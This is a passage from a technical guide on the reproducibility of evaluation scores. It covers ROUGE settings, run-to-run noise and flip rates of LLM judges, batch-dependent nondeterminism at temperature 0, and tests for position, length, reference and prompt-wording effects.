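- Score one short pair whose correct result is known. "The committee rejected the plan" should have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80 against "The committee rejected the proposal", and a package that treats characters as words will give something else.

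Suppose a team summarized 500 news articles in March and got a ROUGE-1 of 41.2. In April it changed the system, and the new summaries of the same articles scored 42.5, an apparent gain of 1.3 points. Someone then scored the March file again and got 42.9. The team's record of the two runs on that file looks like this:

| Setting | March run | April run |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 500 March summaries, checksum 9c41e7 | 500 March summaries, checksum 9c41e7 |
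| References | one per article, checksum 27b0d3 | one per article, checksum 27b0d3 |
| Test set | version 2, no filtering | version 2, no filtering |
| Package | rouge-score 0.1.2 | rouge-score 0.1.2 |
| Score | ROUGE-1, F1 | ROUGE-1, F1 |
| Tokenization and case | package default, lower case | package default, lower case |
| Stemming | off | on |
| Common words | kept | kept |
| Averaging | plain mean, no bootstrapping | plain mean, no bootstrapping |
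| Result | 41.2 | 42.9 |

Stemming is the only difference. When the team switches it off, the March file scores 41.2 again, so stemming explains the whole 1.7 points. The March and April summaries score 42.9 and 42.5 with stemming, and 41.2 and 40.8 without it. The new system scores 0.4 points lower than the old one under either setting. The apparent gain of 1.3 points came from comparing the March score without stemming to the April score with it.

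## Running an LLM judge again on the same text

Matching the settings is enough to reproduce a ROUGE score, but an LLM judge with the same settings can give the same text a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Before interpreting a change in a judge's scores, a team needs to know how much they vary when the judge, its settings and the text stay the same.

### Measuring run-to-run noise

To measure this noise, the team saves the answers and runs the judge several times on every item. Everything else stays the same between runs: the prompt, the order in which the judge sees the answers, the exact model version and the temperature.

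For a pointwise judge, the usual summary is the standard deviation of each item's scores. A summary that gets 7, 8, 7, 7 and 6 in five runs has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.7. For a pairwise judge, the usual summary is the flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from its most common verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, writes it as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

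where N is the number of runs and the n's count how often the judge chose A, chose B or called a tie. Suppose a judge compares five pairs of answers ten times each:

| Pair | A | B | Tie | Flip rate | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 47% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% | 69% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
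| Mean | | | | 18% | 27% |

The last column shows the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and for the third pair of answers, 7 × 3 = 21 of them disagree. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) calls this share the flip rate. Other papers report the share of items whose verdict changed at least once, which is 60% here and grows with the number of runs. The same 50 verdicts therefore give 18%, 27% or 60%, so a reader can't compare two papers without checking which figure each one reports.

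A few runs will miss a lot of instability. An item with a true flip rate of 10% has a 59% chance of getting the same verdict five times in a row.

Caching can also hide a judge's inconsistency, because some services store the reply to a request and return it again when the request is repeated. Ayyagari did not block caching and so treats the measured rates as lower bounds. Unreadable verdicts can make a judge look less consistent than it is if the software counts them as ties. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of one judge's replies hit the length limit before giving a readable verdict. Requiring a fixed output format almost eliminated these failures.

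### Why results change at temperature 0

A language model scores every candidate for the next token, and at temperature 0 it picks the one with the highest score. Even then, the same prompt often produces different text, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show how the order of addition can change a total, using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that language models commonly use, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

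Rounding makes the order of additions matter, but repeating a calculation doesn't necessarily change that order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor and getting identical results every time. The order changes because a server handles several requests together, in a batch, and its software arranges the additions differently for batches of different sizes. A judge's prompt may share the server with two other requests at one moment and thirty at the next. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of varying results.

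Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated this effect in a small model. They recorded its preferred next token at 32,640 points in a set of texts. None of these choices changed when they ran each text alone a second time, but 62 (0.19%) changed when they ran the texts in batches of 32. In all 62 cases, the model's numbers for the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close.

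A judge that explains its reasoning may write 300 tokens before its verdict. At a rate of 0.19% per token, and if the choices are independent, the chance that at least one token changes is about 43%. This is a rough guide, since the rate comes from one small model and most changed words would not alter the verdict. But a model builds on what it has already written, so an early change can lead to a different argument. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

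Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In the worst case, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations in BF16, compared with zero using 32-bit numbers. The models were solving problems, not judging text.

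Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature 0. Between two identical runs, 18–21% of the outcomes changed when the judge reasoned before its verdict, compared with 2–7% when it returned only a label. The label-only judge may be steadier because it writes fewer tokens that can change, but under the standard criteria its prompt also left out other instructions, which could contribute to the difference. The label-only judge also declared far more ties, so its steadier verdicts aren't necessarily better.

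Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random draw of tokens but doesn't affect the arithmetic. Servers can use operations whose results don't depend on the batch, and LMSYS has added them to SGLang, a program for running open models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that such methods can halve the speed, and that using 32-bit numbers roughly doubles the memory and computing power needed. A team that rents a judge from a company usually can't choose either option, so it has to measure the noise.

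Raising the temperature makes a judge's output vary much more. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 answers five times each. The average standard deviation per answer was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), earlier studies found that judges repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

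Temperature 0 mostly hides a judge's uncertainty. A judge that gives A a probability of 51% and B 49% will answer A almost every time, as will one that gives A 99%. In the test with 30 answers, the average of the five scores had a Spearman correlation of about 0.88 with the intended ranking at all three temperatures.

### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan collected two answers to each of 29 questions, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0. The mean flip rate, the share of runs that differed from a judge's most common verdict on a question, was 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight questions above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a question where the most common verdict, a tie, came up in only 22 of 50 runs. Rates above 50% are possible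 because the judges could choose either answer or a tie.

The results for each question in Yagubyan's paper imply that two runs of either judge would disagree at least 18% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that about one in seven verdicts would change on a second run, but that estimate is too low because it uses 13.6%, which is the chance that a single run differs from the majority verdict of 50 runs.

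Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more consistent. Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 trials and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, three matched about 90% and eleven matched 95%. The figure of eleven is an average over very different questions. The 14 steadier questions needed only three trials to reach 95%, while the other 15 needed 15 trials to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. A match shows only that the judge agrees with itself, since repeated votes can share the same error.

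Yagubyan stress-tested the judges with pairs of answers of similar quality. The judges' separate scores for these answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Verdicts should flip less often when one answer is clearly better. The study is also small, and both judges come from one company.

More seriously, the order of the answers changed at random from trial to trial, so a judge's position bias could cause flips without any noise. A judge that always picks the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% if "A" in the results means GPT-4o-mini's answer, but 0% if "A" means whichever answer came first. Under the second meaning, a judge that always picks the better text would have a flip rate near 50%. The paper uses "A" in both senses, and under either one the 13.6% mixes noise with position effects.

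The same doubt applies to Yagubyan's test at temperature 0, where flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers. But one question still had a flip rate of 50%, the rate expected from a judge that chooses by position if the order of the answers was still random.

Newer studies avoid this problem by treating order the same way in every run. Ayyagari always showed the baseline's answer first and ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. Yorke showed the judge each pair in both orders in every run and averaged the two verdicts. Both studies used versions of Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts for chatbots. The table shows their results and Yagubyan's on the same measure.

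| Study | Judge | Temperature | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 4.9% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, label only | 0 | 5.6% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1, reasoning first | 0 | 21.2% |
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | at least 18% |

Yorke's 21.2% is high for temperature 0. Yorke deliberately chose two models that score about equally well, whereas Ayyagari compared ten recent models with an early version of GPT-4, which probably produced fewer close contests. Combining two verdicts also creates more chances for a result to change between a win and a tie. So a team can't take a standard noise level from these studies. Even among Ayyagari's judges, which all ran on one company's servers, the rates on Arena-Hard differ by a factor of about 40.

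### Unstable verdicts and stable averages

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) found far less noise in models' overall scores than in the scores of individual answers. Their paper, *ListQA*, tests models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts. Software matches each item in a model's list to an item in the reference list, a judge marks each match as correct or incorrect, and the marks determine the answer's F1 score. The judge scored three models' answers five times at temperature 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got a different score in at least one run, but no model's overall score moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

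Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran say this is far smaller than the gaps between models. That is true of most of the models they tested, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are only 0.001 apart.

In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o Mini to score 200 answers per task ten times on a German benchmark for public administration, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the metric. The benchmark ranks 39 models, which all score between 0.49 and 0.70 on question answering, so neighbouring models are on average less than 0.006 apart. The researchers conclude that judge noise is about as large as the gap between neighbouring ranks, and they advise readers to treat the ranking as broad tiers.

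Some arithmetic reconciles these findings with Yagubyan's. Suppose a judge compares two systems on 500 items, and each verdict has a 13.6% chance of differing from the item's usual verdict. If the flips are independent, the standard error of the win rate from re-running the judge is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136 \times 0.864}{500}} \approx 0.015$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. This is the maximum because noise is greatest when every item has the same flip rate. If half the items never flip and the rest have a flip rate of 27.2%, the mean is still 13.6% but the standard error falls to 1.4 points. About 68 of the 500 verdicts will be unusual in any one run, but some will favour one system and some the other, and most of them cancel out.

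In Yorke's data, the changes between runs mostly cancelled out. Between the first two runs of the standard setup, 105 of about 500 outcomes changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. That is a net movement of seven; about ten would have been typical if each change had gone either way at random. The overall score went from 52.8 to 54.0 out of 100.

The number of items also explains most of the difference between *ListQA* and *MÖVE*. Dalerci and colleagues report that a single answer's score had a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. Averaging over 200 answers divides this by √200, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.0035 and a 95% interval about 0.014 wide, in the middle of the range they observed. Averaging over 9,045 answers would shrink the interval to about 0.002, which is close to the movement that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found, so the two judges may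 be about equally noisy on a single answer.

A model's rank can change between runs even when its average score is stable. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini on a leaderboard of 28 models using three identical runs of the judge. It came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found the same top three and top five models in all ten runs, but two closely matched models in the middle swapped places in four of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

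Re-running the judge also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro judging Arena-Hard, Ayyagari estimated that six of the nine neighbouring pairs in a ranking of ten models were too close to separate, and that the number would still have been six with a noiseless judge. In that case, a larger set of prompts would help more than a steadier judge.

The calculation depends on flips being independent, so it doesn't cover systematic error, such as when a stricter version of the judge lowers every score.

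The team whose summary scores fell from 7.4 to 6.7 can use the same arithmetic to test for judge noise. Suppose each figure is an average over 500 summaries, and a single summary's score has a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, as Yagubyan found on a 10-point scale. Each average then has a standard error of 0.6/√500, or 0.027, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.038. The fall of 0.7 is about 18 times that, so run-to-run noise can't explain it. The team can find out whether the judge has changed by scoring the old summaries again.

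For a single summary, however, a fall of 0.7 would be unremarkable, because the difference between two scores of the same text has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85.

### Flips between near-equal answers

A flip is not always a mistake. If two answers are equally good, a judge that picks each of them in 25 of 50 runs accurately reflects their equal quality, even though its flip rate is 50%. A judge that picks the same one every time looks more reliable, but its verdicts wrongly suggest that one answer is better.

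Many of Yagubyan's pairs may be like this. When the judges scored the two answers separately, the average gap on a question was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and across all the questions neither answer scored significantly higher. When the same judges compared the answers, they still tended to pick a winner. Yagubyan describes this as an effect of forced choice, but the prompt allowed ties. GPT-4.1-mini settled on a tie for only three of the 29 questions, and GPT-4o-mini for none.

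In other studies, too, verdicts flipped mainly on close calls. When Yorke re-ran the standard setup, the outcome changed on 43% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the clearest preferences. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all of them with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

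That does not prove that the answers were equally good, because in both studies the judge itself determined which calls were close. A judge that can't follow a difficult proof will also give inconsistent verdicts when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Yorke acknowledges that ambiguous prompts and an unstable judge would produce the same pattern. A team can get some evidence about the cause by adding pairs in which one answer contains a deliberate error. If the verdicts on those pairs also change between runs, the judge is the source of the instability.

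The distinction matters most when someone uses the individual verdicts, for instance to train a model on which answer is better or to flag an unsafe reply. For those uses, it is better to record an even split over repeated runs as a tie than to keep the first verdict.

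## Changing the reference, the answer order or the instructions

Rerunning a judge on the same text measures only its random error. To find a systematic error, such as a preference for the first answer, a team has to keep the texts the same and change something that should make no difference, such as the reference, the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions.

Some verdicts change even between identical runs, so the team first repeats the original setup and counts the changes. It then makes one alteration, scores everything again and compares the two counts. If 5% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 20% change when the answers are swapped, the order accounts for about 15 percentage points. Treating this difference as error assumes that the alteration doesn't affect which verdict is correct. Rewording an instruction may change the question slightly, so a different verdict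 isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Swapping the reference

A metric that uses references can be tested by scoring the same outputs against another reference of equal quality. The outputs "The committee rejected the plan" and "The committee accepted the proposal" both have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.80 against the reference "The committee rejected the proposal". If the reference is changed to "The panel turned down the proposal", which means the same thing, the accurate output gets 0.36 and the output with the opposite meaning gets 0.55, because only the latter contains "proposal".

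Some of these chance differences cancel out over a whole test set. A team with several references per item can check how much the ranking still depends on the choice of reference by drawing one at random for each item, scoring every system against the same draw and recording the ranking. After a hundred draws, it can count how often system A ranked above system B.

*References Matter* reports this experiment on three collections of documents. SummEval has 100 news articles with eleven human-written summaries each, and GUMSum has 48 documents from 12 genres with five each. DUC2004 has 489 news articles, most with four summaries of at most 75 characters. Four language models summarized all the documents, and SummEval also has the output of 16 older systems.

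The researchers first scored each human summary against all the others for the same article. On SummEval, the highest and lowest scores for an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average. The systems' scores were less than 20 points apart. The researchers warn that the two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the sets of references differ slightly. Some of the human summaries were also poor. One of the eleven, the highlights from the original news site, scored below almost every system on word-overlap metrics.

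The rankings matter more because people mostly use these metrics to compare systems. The researchers drew one reference per document 100 times, ranked the systems each time and computed Kendall's tau for each pair of rankings. The table shows the averages.

| Metric | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
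| ROUGE-2 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means two draws of references rank about a quarter of system pairs in opposite orders. For BLEURT, the figure is 7%. METEOR, a word-overlap metric, also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, which may be why it was steadier than ROUGE on SummEval.

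The researchers recommend using learned metrics when only one reference is available. The results on SummEval support this advice better than those on the other collections. BERTScore had the least stable rankings in the table on GUMSum, and ROUGE was steadier than either learned metric on DUC2004. The size of the gaps between the systems' scores probably explains much of this. On GUMSum, the four models' BERTScores ranged only from 90.17 to 90.40, so a tiny change could reorder them. Their ROUGE-1 scores on DUC2004 ranged from 37.4 to 47.7, and few choices of references could close gaps that wide. The researchers suggest instead that the rankings on DUC2004 were stable because its summaries are very short.

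Small differences in the table mean little for the collections with four systems. One version of ROUGE averages over the references and another takes the best match, so the two are the same calculation when there is only one reference. Yet the average tau of ROUGE-2 on GUMSum was 0.42 in one version and 0.35 in the other, presumably because the random draws differed.

Extra references generally made the rankings more stable. On SummEval, the best-match version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to be as stable as BERTScore with one, and the averaging version needed fewer. But a stable ranking is not necessarily valid. Although BLEURT was the most stable metric on SummEval, with one reference it usually matched people's ratings of individual summaries less closely than ROUGE did.

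Different people's summaries of the same document can contain different information, so ROUGE scores should depend partly on which summary is the reference. Suppose an article reports that a committee rejected a plan and that the mayor will appeal. If one person's summary mentions the vote and another's mentions the appeal, a system's summary of the vote should score lower against the second. The researchers found that human summaries of the same document were fairly similar in grammar but less so in vocabulary and meaning. Some of the 35 points therefore reflect real differences in content, but the experiment can't show how many.

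This reply works if the score is meant to measure resemblance to one particular summary, but not if it is meant to measure quality, because several selections of content can be equally good. Raters gave the human-written GUMSum summaries averages between 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5 on all four criteria. A system that happens to choose the same facts as the reference writer scores higher than one that writes an equally good summary with different facts.

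A team can separate a metric's sensitivity to wording from disagreement about what belongs in a summary by running the test twice. In the first test, somebody rewords each reference but keeps every fact, so any change in the ranking is due to wording. The second test uses references that different people wrote independently. If the ranking changes only in the second test, the cause is disagreement about content, and the team has to decide which content it wants. Either test is biased if the new references are much longer, contain mistakes or come from one of the models being compared.

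### Swapping the order of two answers

Showing a pairwise judge the same two answers in both orders tests whether order affects its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and three judges compared them. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2% and Claude-v1 for 23.8%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

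Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first answer was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A". The prompt always gave that name to the first answer, even when the answers swapped places. When the researchers changed the names, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and its remaining bias was mostly towards the second answer. Identifying the cause of such a bias therefore requires varying the labels separately from the order.

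Suppose a team compares its March and April summaries of 200 articles, and the judge has to pick a winner:

| Order | April wins | March wins |
|---|---|---|
| April summary first | 118 | 82 |
| March summary first | 88 | 112 |

With only the first order, the team would have reported that the new system won 59% of comparisons. Over both orders, the new system won 206 of 400, or 51.5%. The position flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes with the order, and the team needs the individual verdicts to calculate it. If April won 36 pairs only when it came first and 6 pairs only when it came second, the position flip rate is 42/200, or 21%.

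Position bias also accounts for the direction of the flips. The summary shown first won 118 + 112 = 230 of the 400 comparisons, a proportion of 0.575, which is 0.075 above an even split. A judge can have a high position flip rate and no position bias if its flips favor the first and second positions equally often, as they would if noise were the only cause.

Zheng and colleagues count a win only if an answer wins in both orders, and otherwise call a tie. Under this rule, April would have 82 wins, 76 losses and 42 ties. The rule keeps the advantage of going first out of the result, but the judge is still biased and about a fifth of the comparisons no longer produce a winner.

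Swapping the order of the two answers is close to neutral unless the order carries information. It does if the prompt describes the first answer as the baseline, if the second answer replies to the first or if the answers are successive drafts.

### Judges that are consistently wrong

*Reliability without Validity* describes a much larger test, with 21 judges from nine providers, 118 runs and about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. The researchers used three benchmarks: MT-Bench, with 2,391 human-judged comparisons of chatbot answers; JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of answers labeled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of one preferred and one rejected answer. They also ran 17 of the judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times, with the answers in both orders and caching turned off.

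They measured test-retest reliability with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can compare more than two runs. A value of 1 means that the verdicts were the same in every run. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Position flip rate, MT-Bench | Position flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
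| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges and the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on both. A team that checked reliability only by repeating runs would have picked these two as its most dependable judges. MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict about as often as Qwen on MT-Bench when the answer order was swapped, but it had little position bias and was less consistent between runs, so more of its changes probably came from noise.

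The bias figures are harder to interpret than the flip rates. If a judge never calls a tie, its position bias can be at most half its position flip rate, because a pair with the same winner in both orders gives each position one win. Qwen's reported bias of 0.192 is slightly larger than its entire flip rate. The use of separate runs for the two figures can't explain a gap that large, but the treatment of ties might. If a judge had no favourite position and called 10% of comparisons ties, each position would win 45% of comparisons, and the formula would give a bias of 0.05 unless it excluded the ties.

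The JudgeBench flip rates are enough to support the main conclusion. If only one answer in a pair is correct, a judge that changes its verdict when the answers are swapped must have been wrong at least once. Qwen changed its verdict on 36.7% of the pairs, so at least 18% of its verdicts were wrong, even though its test-retest reliability on JudgeBench was 0.979.

Position effects were usually stronger on harder material. The average position flip rate rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, although the rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell. The researchers used one prompt and turned off or limited the judges' reasoning modes where they could, so a judge with full reasoning might do better or worse.

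The researchers also warn that raw agreement with people makes judges look too good. On MT-Bench, the 21 judges agreed with the human verdicts 79–85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the difference to chance agreement on balanced labels, but balanced labels would give higher kappas. At 85% agreement, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.70 with two equally common labels and 0.78 with three. The paper reports about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement.

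A more likely explanation is that the two statistics cover different comparisons. The agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and the kappa seems to include them. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of votes when ties were excluded, where chance would give 50%, but on only 66% when ties were included, where chance would give 33%. Correcting the second figure for chance gives 0.49, almost exactly the kappa in the newer paper. On RewardBench, which has no human ties, the two statistics are consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of the labels, which should give a kappa of about 0.91, and the newer paper reports 0.90.

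If ties are the cause of the low kappas, judges and people disagree about which answers are equally good, but the judges may still be good at choosing the better of two answers. A team that reports both agreement and kappa should compute them on the same comparisons.

Judge rankings also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places, although the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Small changes in kappa could reorder the MT-Bench ranks, because all 21 kappas fall within 0.135 of each other, compared with a spread of 0.604 on JudgeBench.

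### Making an answer longer

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour a longer answer whether or not it is better. To test for it, a team pads an answer with text that adds no information and asks the judge to compare the padded version with the original, in both orders. Repetition makes an answer slightly worse, so the judge may prefer the original or call a tie, and it fails only if it prefers the padded version.

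Zheng and colleagues tested whether language models acting as judges prefer padded answers, using 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased each list, and the researchers inserted the new version before the original, so a list of five points became a list of ten that made each point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in two (8.7%).

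*Reliability without Validity* computed the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. It concluded that length bias had become much less of a problem, at least with the one prompt it used.

These correlations are surprisingly low. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report that people chose the longer answer in roughly 70% of the usable MT-Bench comparisons. A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of comparisons would still choose the longer answer at least 55% of the time. If length is coded as longer or shorter, that gives a correlation of about 0.1, ten times the reported maximum. This is a rough check because the two papers selected their comparisons differently, but it suggests a problem in how the reported correlations were calculated. For example, if the software reversed the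 verdicts but not the length differences when the answers swapped places, the correlations from the two orders would cancel out.

A correlation alone can't measure length bias, because longer answers may be better, in which case an unbiased judge will also prefer them. The padding test avoids this problem because the two versions contain the same information.

### Rewording the instructions

To test the instructions, a team rewords the judge's prompt without changing the task, the answers or their order. Yagubyan tried this with two prompts, two judges and ten questions. The majority verdict over 20 trials changed in five of the 20 pairs of judge and question. However, the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, and many of the answers were so close in quality that a majority could have changed by chance.

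Bellibatlu and colleagues separated the effect of wording from noise. They gave 880 items to 25 judges and had each judge assess an item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The cost of rewording is

$$\text{cost} = \text{agreement between repeats of one wording} - \text{agreement between the two wordings}$$

For example, if a judge agrees with itself on 96% of repeated items and 90% of reworded ones, rewording lowers its self-agreement by 0.06. Rewording lowered self-agreement on all four tasks the researchers tested. The largest drop was 0.181, when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, and the next largest was 0.057. A five-point scale leaves more room for small shifts than the other tasks, which asked for a yes or no or for the better of two texts, but coherence still had the largest drop when the researchers reduced its scale to two categories.

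The subtraction can make a noisy judge look robust. A judge that agrees with itself on only 60% of repeats has little agreement left to lose when the wording changes. When the researchers ran the same judge inside agent software, its agreement with itself fell more than its agreement between wordings, so the difference shrank. They therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time.

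They also checked that both wordings in each pair allowed the same answers, gave "yes" the same meaning and concerned the same quality, because one prompt in an earlier version of the benchmark, since withdrawn, had reversed the meaning of the answers. If one prompt is "Is this statement correct?" and the other is "Does this statement contain an error?", a perfectly consistent judge will answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other, and the software will record a disagreement on every item.

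Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found much larger effects. They took a set of established judge prompts, wrote four paraphrases of each, and tested five models on 12 datasets at a temperature close to 0. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Kappa was 0.89 when they ran the same prompt five times, but averaged 0.40 across the original prompt and its four paraphrases. Rating open-ended answers from 1 to 10 had one of the lowest values, 0.28, and checking whether an answer followed from the evidence had the highest, 0.69.

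Fleiss' kappa understates agreement on rating scales because it treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, just like a 1 and a 10. But the yes-or-no tasks also had low values, between 0.26 and 0.39.

The paraphrases were also less neutral than those in *JudgeSense*. One prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and its paraphrase asks whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense but correct explanation could pass the first test and fail the second. Three people rated how well the prompts matched in the task they asked for, and the average was 76 out of 100, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning.

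Subasic and colleagues answer this objection well. They gave the same reworded instructions to ten human annotators, whose Fleiss' kappa was 0.80. If the paraphrases had changed the task substantially, the annotators should have disagreed more as well. People may ignore small differences in wording that seem unintended, while a judge model responds to them. That is still a problem for a team that wants to use the judge in place of people.

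No wording was consistently best, so the researchers suggest combining the verdicts from several prompts. A team that does this has to use the same prompts for every system and every month, because changing them would change the measurement.

### Adding more rules to the prompt

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 exchanges between a user and an AI model. They used 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Each judge checked every exchange against one rule at a time and against all 57 together, five times each.

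In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the model says it generally is, gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, such as medical advice, but found none when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full set, and almost all of these differences were towards leniency. The differences came from the judges' verdicts on individual rules, not from how they combined those verdicts. When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict, the two nearly always matched.

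The paper's main measure compares the overall verdict with the separate ones. If breaking any rule breaks the set, then

$$Y_{\text{set}} = \max(Y_1, Y_2, \ldots, Y_K)$$

where K is the number of rules and each Y is 1 for a violation, 1/2 for "unsure" and 0 for no violation. The share of exchanges that broke this equation rose from about 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57.

Some of that rise would happen even if context had no effect. Suppose a judge that sees one rule at a time wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, and that these errors are independent. With 57 rules, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁷, or 68%. If the judge correctly found no violation when it saw all 57 rules together, it would contradict its separate verdicts on most exchanges. Comparing violation rates for individual rules gives better evidence of an effect of context, because it doesn't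 combine 57 chances of an error.

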